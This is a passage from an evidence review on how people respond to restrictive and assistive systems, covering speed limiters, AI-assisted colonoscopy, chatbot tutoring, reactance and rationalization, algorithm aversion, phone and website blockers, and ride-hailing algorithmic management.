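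A driver who switches off her speed limiter removes the restriction for the rest of the trip, and the British field trial suggests that she will then drive much as she did before she had it. An optional limiter can still help people who speed by accident, but it will do less to stop people who speed on purpose.

### Alcohol ignition locks

An alcohol ignition lock is a breath tester that stops a car from starting if the driver has drunk too much. Courts and licensing authorities use these locks for people convicted of drink-driving. Like a limiter, a lock restricts choice, though a determined person can get around it by driving another car.

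In a 2004 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical and public health evidence, Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy found one randomised trial of ignition locks and several less rigorous studies. In the trial, offenders were about 64% less likely to reoffend while they had a lock. The reviewers found no evidence in any of the studies that the benefit lasted after the lock was removed.

This is reversion again, and a likely reason is that the lock stops a person from driving after drinking but does not change how much he drinks or how he plans to get home. An authority that removes every lock after a fixed period therefore removes some from people who still need them. It could instead wait until a driver has gone several months without failing a breath test.

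### Doctors after AI assistance

An AI polyp detector marks suspicious spots on the video during a colonoscopy, but it doesn't restrict the doctor, who can still examine anything else on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, which raised concern that doctors who use such a detector get worse at working without one.

The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced the detector, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this an early signal but notes that the study was not randomised, so the season or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical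 AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after the detector was removed altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

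| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved significantly with the detector. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Most of the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few procedures after removal, which raised the group's overall rate.

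Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients. Any harm might then fade once the detector is gone. They mention research in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used a detector. Doctors who switch between working with and without AI may forget to search the whole picture when working without it. The Polish result would then reflect a lost habit, like the one in Lund, rather than a lost skill.

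The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied much on the detector, since it did not improve their results. And the trial was too small to rule out some loss of skill. Its figures for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a small improvement to a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem for the inexperienced doctors. On average, the procedures they did after the AI was removed came about a year and a half after the ones they did before they had it. Doctors at that stage might have been expected to improve with practice, so an unchanged rate could mean that the detector prevented some learning. Testing this would require a similar group who trained without AI.

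### Unaided work after help from a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did use comparison groups in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In three experiments, they randomly assigned people to solve problems alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The table shows how people did on those three.

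| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though the difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant.

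The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

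These people probably did not lose any skill, since ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. More likely, they missed some practice. The people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake.

Reduced effort probably also explains part of the gap. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel unusually slow. Participants received the same pay even if they gave up, so they might have tried harder in an exam.

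How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted to understand the problems may have both asked for hints and tried harder later.

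These experiments tested people immediately, so they don't show whether the effect would last until the next day. Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of learning in courses. Barcaui found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse later. Bastani and colleagues found that high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they had to work without it. A version of the AI designed to guide students through problems partly prevented the harm.

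### When a restriction protects a skill

Neither GPT-5 in the sidebar nor the polyp detector restricted its users' choices. The evidence on lost skill therefore comes from systems that assist people, while the evidence on reversion comes mostly from systems that restrict them. Restrictive systems may also erode skills, but the speed-limiter trials hardly tested for this, because keeping to a speed limit takes attention more than skill.

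A restriction could strengthen or weaken a user's skill, depending on which option it removes. If a tutoring program doesn't give the answer, the student can't copy it and has to practise. When diagnosis software accepts only five conditions, a doctor has no reason to think of a sixth. After a few years she may be worse at recalling rare diseases, and nobody will notice while the software is running.

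A hospital could check for this by testing doctors on past cases without the list, before it installs the software and at intervals afterwards. If their unaided accuracy had fallen, it could remind them to consider conditions beyond the usual five. Doctors whose accuracy recovered after the reminder would have lost only the habit of looking further, while the others might need retraining before the hospital could safely withdraw the list.

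## Resisting a restriction and coming to accept it

Drivers in the Lund speed-limiter trial enjoyed driving less the longer they had the device. In Britain, drivers' satisfaction with their limiters fell at first and then recovered. Social psychology has a theory that fits each response, and the two theories predict opposite reactions to losing an option.

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966) predicts that people will resist a restriction. Reactance is the motive to win back a threatened or lost freedom, and it makes people want the blocked option more. In an early experiment, people who learned that they couldn't choose a particular record as a gift rated it as much more desirable. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) discusses cases in which unsolicited advice can also provoke reactance and lead people to do the opposite of what was recommended, so a system that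 blocks nothing may still meet some resistance.

Rationalization is the tendency to see an unavoidable restriction more favourably and to value the lost freedom less. Research on cognitive dissonance has found that people often talk themselves into liking what they have already chosen or done. System-justification theory holds that people want to see the social order they live under as legitimate. Both suggest that people come to accept what they can't change.

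### Certain and uncertain restrictions

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that both theories are right, but about different restrictions. Studies of rationalization had mostly looked at things that had already happened or certainly would. Studies of reactance had usually left people a way around the restriction, since someone who can't have a record as a gift can still buy it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting an unbeatable restriction wastes effort, but if there is a chance of winning, wanting the option more gives a person a reason to fight.

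In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits than those who had read only about safety. Those who thought it was only likely were less favourable than the safety-only group, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

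Both effects came from students who drove often. For them, the regression coefficients were 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the likely one, so the two effects were about equally strong. Students who seldom drove showed neither effect, perhaps because they had little to lose.

These students might have reasoned that a law with no opponents must be a good one. To check, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, and told half of them that it concerned India. People judging only the law's merits should have reacted similarly to both countries. But the certainty of the ban affected only those who read about the United States. They rated using a phone at the wheel as less important if the ban was certain and more important if it might fail. Their ratings did not detectably differ between a very small chance of failure and a reasonable one, so even a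 slim hope of keeping a freedom may provoke reactance.

The experiments had only about 25 people per group in one and 32 in the other, so their estimates are imprecise, and direct replications are hard to find. Participants were also reacting to a few sentences about a future law, and none had lost a freedom or lived without it. Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages, may be too abhorrent to rationalize even if they are certain to take effect.

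### When people cannot leave

A restriction on leaving a place may affect how people view everything else about it. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010), in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, report three experiments on this. People who read that their country was hard to leave defended it more strongly, even on matters unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women. The researchers found a similar effect with participants' own university.

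*People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of the experiments, which had only 28 participants, all Canadian women. Half read that moving out of Canada would become harder over the next few years, and the other half read that it would become easier. All of them then read about inequality between the sexes, including a 20% gap in starting salaries. Those who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a systemic problem with their country.

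With about 14 women in each group, a few unusual answers could have created the difference. The study also compared women who expected leaving Canada to be harder with women who expected it to be easier, so it can't show which group's views changed. Feeling trapped may have made the first group defend Canada, or the prospect of an easy exit may have made the second group more critical of it.

### After a restriction takes effect

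Laurin later looked for rationalization outside the laboratory in three field studies published in 2018, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles were more favourable to it than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. Across the United States, people reported more positive attitudes to Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his inauguration than before it, even if they had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

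The third study followed smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. After the law took effect, smokers lowered their estimates of how much of their smoking had been in those places. Smokers who answered the second survey just before the law took effect did not change their estimates. Laurin interprets the drop as smokers playing down how much the law affected them. They may also have been reluctant to admit to smoking in places where it had just become illegal.

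Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, used far more data. They found in both surveys and experiments that people objected more to measures that had not yet begun than to those already in place. The existing surveys included 49,674 people and the six experiments 4,629, according to *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, an abstract for a talk on the work. The surveys covered smoking bans at work in several European countries, seat-belt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands. In the experiments, British and German participants considered measures such as a vaccine mandate or a tax on meat. Half read that the measure was about to begin, and half that it had been in place for a year.

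The researchers attribute this to a shift in attention rather than to rationalization. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), people who hear about a new rule think first about what they will personally lose. Once the rule is in place, they pay more attention to what society gains. In support of this account, one experiment found that describing the social benefits in advance made people less inclined to reject a measure. But people who read that a rule had lasted a year may also have assumed it was working. The BPS's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* notes that the research did not account for people's trust in government.

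Reactance can also affect behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, studied attitudes in Germany and the United States while governments were still debating compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They found that reactance to a mandate could reduce people's intention to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures, an effect that a survey about the mandate alone would miss.

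### Adaptive preferences and learning

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model for adaptive preferences, which people form or change because other options are out of reach, usually without noticing. Elster did not count preferences that people change on purpose, as when someone who can't afford to travel cultivates an interest in local history.

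Learning that a restriction is harmless can look much the same from outside as adapting to it. Suppose a driver no longer minds her speed limiter after three months. She may have stopped wanting to speed because she can't, which would be an adaptive preference. Or she may have timed her journeys and found that speeding used to save her only two minutes a day, in which case her new opinion is better informed than her old one.

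One way to tell an adaptive preference from a learned lesson is to restore the option. The preference should then fade, while a lesson about journey times should last. The British speed-limiter trial suggests that both can happen in the same group. Its drivers became less convinced that speeding saves time, but sped about as much as before once the limiters were off. The test isn't perfect, because a habit can also outlast a restriction without the person having learned anything.

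Timing also helps distinguish adaptation from learning, since learning from experience takes time. The San Franciscans who answered Laurin's survey had lived with the bottle ban for a week at most, so few of them can have learned much about life without bottled water. Drivers who come to accept a limiter after six months have had plenty of time to learn, so their change of mind is much weaker evidence of adaptation.

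### How little control people need

People who are reluctant to use an algorithm may accept it if they can change its output slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how American high school students had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They offered participants a statistical model to help, told them it was off by 17.5 points on average, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Before starting, most participants had to choose between relying on the model and relying entirely on themselves.

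*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different task, predicting the number of bicycles rented in a given hour. The table shows how many people chose the model in each study.

| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | None | 32% |
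| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 points on every forecast | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 points | 71% |
| | Up to 5 points | 71% |
| | Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | None | 51% |
| | Up to 50 bicycles | 74% |

In the second experiment, almost as many people chose the model when they could move its forecasts by 2 points out of 100 as when they could move them by 10. On average, those who could change forecasts by 10 points changed them by 5, and those who could change them by 2 changed them by 1.3. Bohlen and colleagues confirm that control matters, but they don't show that so little is enough, because their adjustment of 50 bicycles is large compared with the average of 190 rentals an hour. They also showed some participants how the model worked, but this made no significant difference to how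 many chose it.

A third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 818 people, comes closer to a system that people have to obey. For the first ten forecasts, half of the participants had to accept the model's figures unchanged, while the others could adjust them. Those who couldn't adjust the figures were less satisfied with the process, although their forecasts were at least as accurate. For the next ten forecasts, everyone could choose whether to use the model alone. Only 12% of those who had been unable to adjust its figures did so, compared with 30% of those who had been able to.

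More than 80% of every group, including those who had been forced to accept the model's forecasts, went on using it in some form, most of them with the right to make changes. The 12% figure may also be low because people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they never found out how inaccurate theirs would have been.

Giving people control can make decisions better or worse, depending on what they would do otherwise. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who refused the model used their own forecasts, which were much less accurate. In the last round of the third experiment, people who used their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 points, while those who adjusted the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9. Even if their adjustments had made the model a little worse, persuading them to use it would still have improved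 their forecasts.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task but removed the model's advantage in accuracy. Its 292 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, chose between a model and an equally accurate person. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the forecast unchanged, and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. With adjustment allowed, they were also more confident in their forecasts, but their average error rose from 17.4 points to 18.0.

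That is a small loss, but the participants were also poor at catching serious mistakes. They adjusted 60% of the forecasts with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and made smaller changes to the ones with large errors. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, so a student whose result was far from what those facts suggested would have surprised them too. On the Oxford Business Law Blog, Sele and Chugunova conclude that human oversight is "not a silver bullet". It would probably work better if the overseer had information that the model didn't have.

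These findings seem to conflict with those of Laurin and colleagues. People were more hostile to a new law when they read that it might fail, but more willing to use an algorithm when they could move its forecasts by 2 points. Those who read about the law could hope to escape the whole restriction but could do nothing in the meantime. Those who chose the algorithm could not stop using it, but they could adjust every forecast slightly. If this difference explains the conflict, a permanent speed limiter that drivers can override three times a month might annoy them less than one they can never override but that a court might cancel at any time. An experiment could test this by separately varying whether people can override a restriction and whether they might escape it altogether.

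### Does being unable to escape make people favour a system?

It is tempting to conclude from the research on rationalization that people will come to favour an automated system because they can't escape it. The argument needs four premises:

1. People can't escape the system, and they know it.
2. People who know they can't escape a restriction come to see it more favourably.
3. This is as true of software as it is of laws and countries.
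4. People who see a restriction more favourably also favour the system that imposes it.

Many automated systems leave people some way out, and even a court-ordered limiter in Virginia is only temporary. Laurin and colleagues count a temporary restriction as less than absolute, so their theory would predict reactance to many of these systems. But whether people believe they can escape a restriction matters more than whether they actually can. A driver who doesn't know she can switch off her speed assistance may rationalize it, and a courier with no other job to go to may feel stuck with an app he could delete.

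The evidence that people soften towards restrictions they can't escape is fairly good, since the small experiments, the field studies and the much larger surveys all agree. But objecting less to a restriction is different from favouring it, and attention to social benefits may explain part of the change. The forecasting experiment also shows that people can dislike a process they have no power to change. This result doesn't refute the theory, because the comparison group had more control, not just more hope of escape. People without control might have been even less satisfied if they had thought they could escape.

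The argument is weakest where it extends findings about laws to software. Most of the evidence concerns rules that apply to everyone and serve a public purpose. If opposition fades because people start to notice what society gains, it should fade for a speed limiter but not for an app that hides better-paid trips from a courier to save the company money. If it fades because people can't bear to resent what they are stuck with, it should fade for both. Tracking opposition to both kinds of system over several months would help show which explanation is right.

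Software can also hide a restriction completely, whereas a law has to be public to work. A doctor who doesn't know that her software has dropped a diagnosis can't resent the restriction or rationalize it. A visible restriction, however, can interrupt people many times a day. A driver who feels the pedal push back on every street is repeatedly reminded of what she has lost, which might keep reactance going longer than a law she rarely thinks about would.

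Some direct evidence of resentment comes from compulsory software. Guo (2024), in *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, surveyed 449 first- and second-year students at a Chinese university that had required them to use a running app. The scheme had run for five years, so it was well established before they arrived. Students who felt more reactance had worse attitudes to the running (a path coefficient of −0.63, where 0 would mean no relationship). A sense of lost freedom was more closely linked to having to give up other activities than to having to make an extra effort. Guo also mentions reports that some students hire others to run for them.

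Students answered this survey only once, so it doesn't show whether their resentment was growing or fading. Its coefficients show that reactance was associated with negative attitudes, but not how many students felt either. The survey also had no comparison group that used the app voluntarily or had to run without it, so the students may have resented the running more than the software. If they could pay someone else to run for them, the requirement wasn't inescapable.

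Even people who rationalize a restriction may not favour the system behind it. Laurin and colleagues measured attitudes to lower speed limits and the importance of using a phone at the wheel, but not affection for the government. The emigration experiments come closer to measuring support for the system, because people defended their country on matters that had nothing to do with leaving it. A similar effect among couriers might lead those who felt unable to leave an app to blame low pay on a quiet week instead of on the company. They could do so without being fond of the app.

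Rationalization and attachment also lead to different predictions about how people react when they can leave a system. If a courier thinks well of an app only because he is stuck with it, his good opinion should fade when a rival company offers him work. If he is attached to it, he should be sorry to leave. Reactions to losing a system are harder to interpret. Users who protest when a company withdraws a chatbot model may be attached to it, but reactance could also make them want it more, especially while they still hope the company will bring it back.

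## Consent: restrictions people choose and restrictions they work under

Ontario's smokers and the students with the compulsory running app had no say in their restrictions. Other people choose theirs by installing software that blocks websites or removing a distracting app from their own tablet, both of which Laibson (2018) lists as common commitments. Workers are in between, because they agree to a job and its restrictions come with it. If a person in any of these positions says she is content with the system, she could mean the restriction itself, the result it brings, the choices it leaves her or the money.

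### Why people might want fewer options

A commitment device is useful to someone who expects to be tempted. John explains in *When Commitment Fails* that people who know their preferences will shift at the wrong moment may pay to remove the tempting option beforehand. Economists often model this shift as present bias, in which a person values whatever happens now in full but multiplies the value of whatever happens later by a number β (beta) between 0 and 1.

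Suppose an hour of scrolling in bed gives Nadia 6 units of pleasure and tiredness the next day that amounts to 8 units of discomfort. Her β is 0.5, so she gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. At bedtime only the pleasure is immediate, so she compares 6 with 4 (0.5 × 8) and scrolls. At breakfast both are still to come, so she compares 3 (0.5 × 6) with 4 and would rather not scroll that night. If she sets a blocker at breakfast and can't undo it at bedtime, her morning decision stands. The model gives no reason to favor her morning preference over her bedtime one, unless she would still favor it after thinking it over.

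A phone blocker appeals to someone only if she foresees that she will have trouble putting the phone down. If she expects to manage unaided, she will see the blocker only as an obstacle. Laibson calls people who don't foresee their lapses naive agents, and they prefer not to be restricted. Demand for a restriction therefore reflects self-knowledge as well as need, and some of the people with the worst problem may not want help.

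### The phone experiment

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people want limits on their phone use and whether the limits work. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. Everyone installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for any app on the phone.

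Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, the software closed the app. Some participants could then extend their time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't extend it at all.

Setting limits was optional and the researchers offered no reward for it, but 89% of the group at some point set limits that were tighter than their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Only about 4% permanently opted out of the limits. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of six tempting apps (counting web browsers as one) by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. In the final week, the reduction was still 19 minutes a day.

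Participants spent much of that time on other apps or devices. Their use of other apps rose by about 12 minutes a day, and they reported spending about 4 more minutes on the tempting services on other devices, though this second increase was only marginally significant. The net saving may have been as little as 6 minutes a day. But people may still be happy with the change if they prefer what they switched to, such as a crossword instead of Facebook.

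Allcott and colleagues estimated how much people valued the limits by giving them a list of choices between keeping the limits for another three weeks and losing them in return for cash. The cash offers started at $20 and decreased, and the offer at which a person stopped taking the cash showed how much she valued the limits. The average was $4.20. About 58% would give up some money to keep the limits, and 20% would give up more than $10. These valuations are rough, since only about 0.2% of participants received what they chose.

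The participants seem to have liked the result more than the restriction. Their limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if strictly enforced, but the actual effect was less than half that, mainly because people extended their time. They reported less mindless use and less difficulty putting the phone down, and viewed the phone's effect on their lives more favourably. Their overall well-being did not improve significantly.

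The researchers did not switch the limits off and then measure what people did, so the experiment doesn't show whether users came to depend on them. They did measure app use after a separate treatment ended. That treatment paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the same apps over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the second three-week period after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. The British drivers, by contrast, went back to speeding as soon as their limiters were off.

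People can agree to a commitment device without understanding their own weaknesses. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts for going to the gym in an experiment with 1,248 people. Many accepted, and the contracts increased attendance, but mistaken beliefs and haphazard valuations explained some of the demand. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept their limits for weeks, whereas a gym member accepts an unfamiliar contract once. Participants who set tighter limits were also more likely to have said they wanted to cut down.

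The 89% figure describes people whom the surveys had asked to choose limits and encouraged to put them into effect. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants were moderately or very interested in setting limits. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that most major platforms and devices already offer tools for setting limits, but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus.

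### How strict a blocker people will keep

People abandon strict blockers much more often. In a 2025 trial, researchers asked participants to block all internet access on their smartphones for two weeks. Only 57% installed the blocker, and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, from the McCombs School of Business. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, the paper on the trial, reports that average screen time in the group that began the block first fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 during the block, then rose to 265 afterwards, reversing about two thirds of the reduction.

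A blocker can also be too strict for its own purpose. In *Less Is Not Always More* (2026), Chen and Chan report a four-week randomised experiment with 217 Americans whose computers blocked some or all social media. Partial blocking increased the time people spent working, and complete blocking reduced it. Introducing the restriction gradually worked better than imposing it at once. They estimate that people would lose about 20 working days a year with complete blocking and gain about 6 with partial blocking, based on the assumption that behaviour over the four weeks would continue for a year. In *Do social media blockers actually boost productivity*, Chan told the Carlson School of Management that he expects many people to delete a complete blocker within days.

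A short delay may be enough for some people. The app One Sec makes users pause for a breath before another app opens. In a field study cited in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, it reduced Instagram use and increased people's sense of control without noticeably frustrating them. Allcott and colleagues suggest why this might work. If temptation fades quickly, a person who has to wait two minutes will make a choice closer to the one she would have made in advance, and she can still open the app if she has a good reason to.

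Loose limits may even increase use. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a time limit on an activity, such as browsing Pinterest during a five-minute task, spent longer on it than people without one. Very low limits, such as 15 seconds, did not have this effect. Perhaps people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up.

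### When someone else sets the block

Marotta and Acquisti (2017), in *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity*, compared a block that people chose with one that the researchers imposed. Their 455 participants did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work, and all installed Freedom, an app that blocks websites. Freedom blocked nothing for the first two weeks. For the next two weeks, participants were in one of three randomly assigned groups. Freedom still blocked nothing for the first group. For the second, it blocked Facebook and YouTube for six hours every weekday. The third could choose what to block and when.

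Workers with the imposed block earned roughly a quarter more per hour than the first group in the following week, and made fewer mistakes in a proofreading task. Workers who could choose showed no significant change. About 30% of them never used the blocker, and the rest averaged an hour and a half a day. Some couldn't decide what to block, and some kept the sessions short to avoid going long without their favourite sites.

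The gain in earnings is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 3% to 59% based on the standard error in this preliminary draft. Workers who were heavily involved with technology and social media gained less and may have lost earnings. The result is compatible with Chen and Chan's, since blocking two sites for part of the day is closer to their partial block than to their complete one.

Few workers dropped out, and those with the imposed block were no more likely to leave. Marotta and Acquisti take this as a sign that dislike of the app didn't lead people to stop using it. But the workers were paid to take part, so they may have stayed only because the money was worth the inconvenience. They had also agreed to join the study and could leave it, so the "imposed" block was much milder than a court order.

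People can restrict themselves effectively. Patterson (2018) tested three tools on students taking an online statistics course hosted by Stanford University. One let them commit in advance to a daily time limit on distracting websites, one reminded them when they were wasting time, and one offered to block distracting sites for up to an hour when they opened the course page. Students with the advance limit did better on the course than those with either of the other tools or no tool.

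The timing of the decision may explain why the self-chosen restriction worked for Patterson's students but not for the Mechanical Turk workers. The students could decide once, before they were tempted. Only about 10% of the workers who used Freedom scheduled repeated sessions, so most of the others had to decide again each time they started work.

Some people would accept a restriction only if others had it too. A teenager who gives up social media alone may miss what her friends are doing, but she loses much less if they all give it up. Allcott and colleagues describe an American pledge, "Wait Until 8th", in which parents agree not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. It takes effect only once at least ten families from the same school and grade have signed. The pledge is a commitment device for the parents, but it also imposes a restriction on their children.

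### Handing over choices for convenience

People also give up choices to save effort. A shopper who buys whatever a website lists first can still choose any other product, so the website hasn't restricted her choice. But if she never looks further, the effect is similar to a restriction.

Taking an option without comparing all the others can be sensible. If comparing twenty kettles would take half an hour and save a shopper £2, she does better to take the first reasonable one, even if it isn't the best.

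In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) report five experiments in which consumers followed algorithmic recommendations even when the recommended products were inferior. They attribute this to consumers' belief that algorithms know more about the products than they do. This explanation differs from the effort account of automation bias. Making comparison easier should help shoppers who defer to save effort, but those who think the algorithm knows better may see that another product looks superior and still defer.

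A shopper's satisfaction afterwards doesn't settle whether she chose well. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research which found that music recommendations shape people's preferences as well as reflecting them. A listener who enjoys a recommended song may have liked it anyway, or may like it partly because the service recommended it. Her enjoyment is real either way, but in the second case it is poor evidence that the recommendation matched the taste she already had.

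*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments, with 841 participants in total, on how much control people will give up for a better result. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each could offer an expected return of 3% or 21%, and each could either invest the money automatically or give advice that the participant could refuse. Participants rated which they would choose, from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows the average ratings.

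| Whose offer varied | Return of 3% | Return of 21% | Invests automatically | Person has final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's | 2.57 | 4.97 | 3.49 | 3.99 |
| The human expert's | 4.80 | 2.67 | 4.10 | 3.43 |

Participants favoured whichever adviser offered more money or more control, and showed no significant overall preference for humans or algorithms. A higher return raised the average rating by more than two points, while giving participants the final say raised it by only 0.5 to 0.7.

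The gap between returns of 3% and 21% is very large, and control might have mattered more if the returns had been 9% and 10%. If ratings rise steadily with the return, participants valued the final say roughly as much as an extra 4 to 6 percentage points of return. On an investment of £1,000, that is £40 to £60, which many investors would consider a high price for a veto.

The choice was also hypothetical, so Schaap and Bosse gave participants in the second experiment £1 to invest. Elsewhere in the research, they asked about dating as well as finance, and found that people weigh control and results differently in different settings. The conversion above therefore shouldn't be applied to other decisions.

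The people in these experiments who picked an automatic investor gave up control in return for money. There is no evidence that they liked giving it up, and most would presumably have preferred an investor that offered the same return and left them the final say.

### Restrictions that come with a job

When an employer restricts internet access, the rule can help workers stay on task, as a commitment device would, or it can feel like excessive control, according to IZA's *The online temptation*, a summary of a laboratory experiment. This feeling of excessive control was strong among highly reciprocal workers, who tend to repay good treatment with more effort and bad treatment with less. They valued freedom from control at least as much as a generous wage. For workers without this tendency, the help with temptation mattered more.

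Adrian Ward, one of the researchers behind the trial of blocking mobile internet, recommends letting employees decide whether to join such a scheme, perhaps by a vote. A vote would make the restriction more legitimate, but it would be a commitment device only for those who voted in favour, while the rest would be under a restriction their colleagues chose for them.

Ride-hailing apps restrict far more of a worker's day. They use algorithmic management, in which software makes decisions a human manager would otherwise make, such as whom to hire, how to evaluate workers and when to discipline them. *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (Cameron, 2024), a seven-year study of ride-hailing drivers, found that many liked the work and felt it gave them choice.

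Cameron attributes this to the way the app breaks the job into many small decisions. In a typical shift, a driver may complete only a dozen rides but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times, she told Knowledge at Wharton. The driver decides whether to accept a trip, whether to follow the suggested route and how to rate the passenger. "It's a small choice, but it is very real," she said of these interactions. Drivers don't decide how the company calculates fares or when it removes someone from the platform.

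Cameron uses "consent" to mean active, enthusiastic participation that brings workers' efforts into line with the company's interests. She found that drivers take part in two ways. Some mostly follow the app's suggestions in the hope that this will pay. Others try to manipulate the app, for example by switching it off and on, or by declining several trips in a row to push up prices. Both groups come to see themselves as skilled, and both keep driving, which is what the company wants.

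This account persuasively explains why a controlling system might not feel controlling, but it also makes consent hard to disprove. If obeying the app and outwitting it both count as consent, a driver can withhold consent only by leaving or by refusing to put real effort into the work. A driver who games the app because she thinks the pay is unfair may be participating actively without approving of the arrangement.

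It also matters whether the drivers' tactics work. Someone who moves to a busier area and gets a good fare may credit her own skill when she was lucky. Researchers could compare the earnings of drivers who use a tactic with those of similar drivers who don't. If the tactic made no difference, the choice would resemble the useless second button in the drone experiment, though the driver could still drive wherever she liked.

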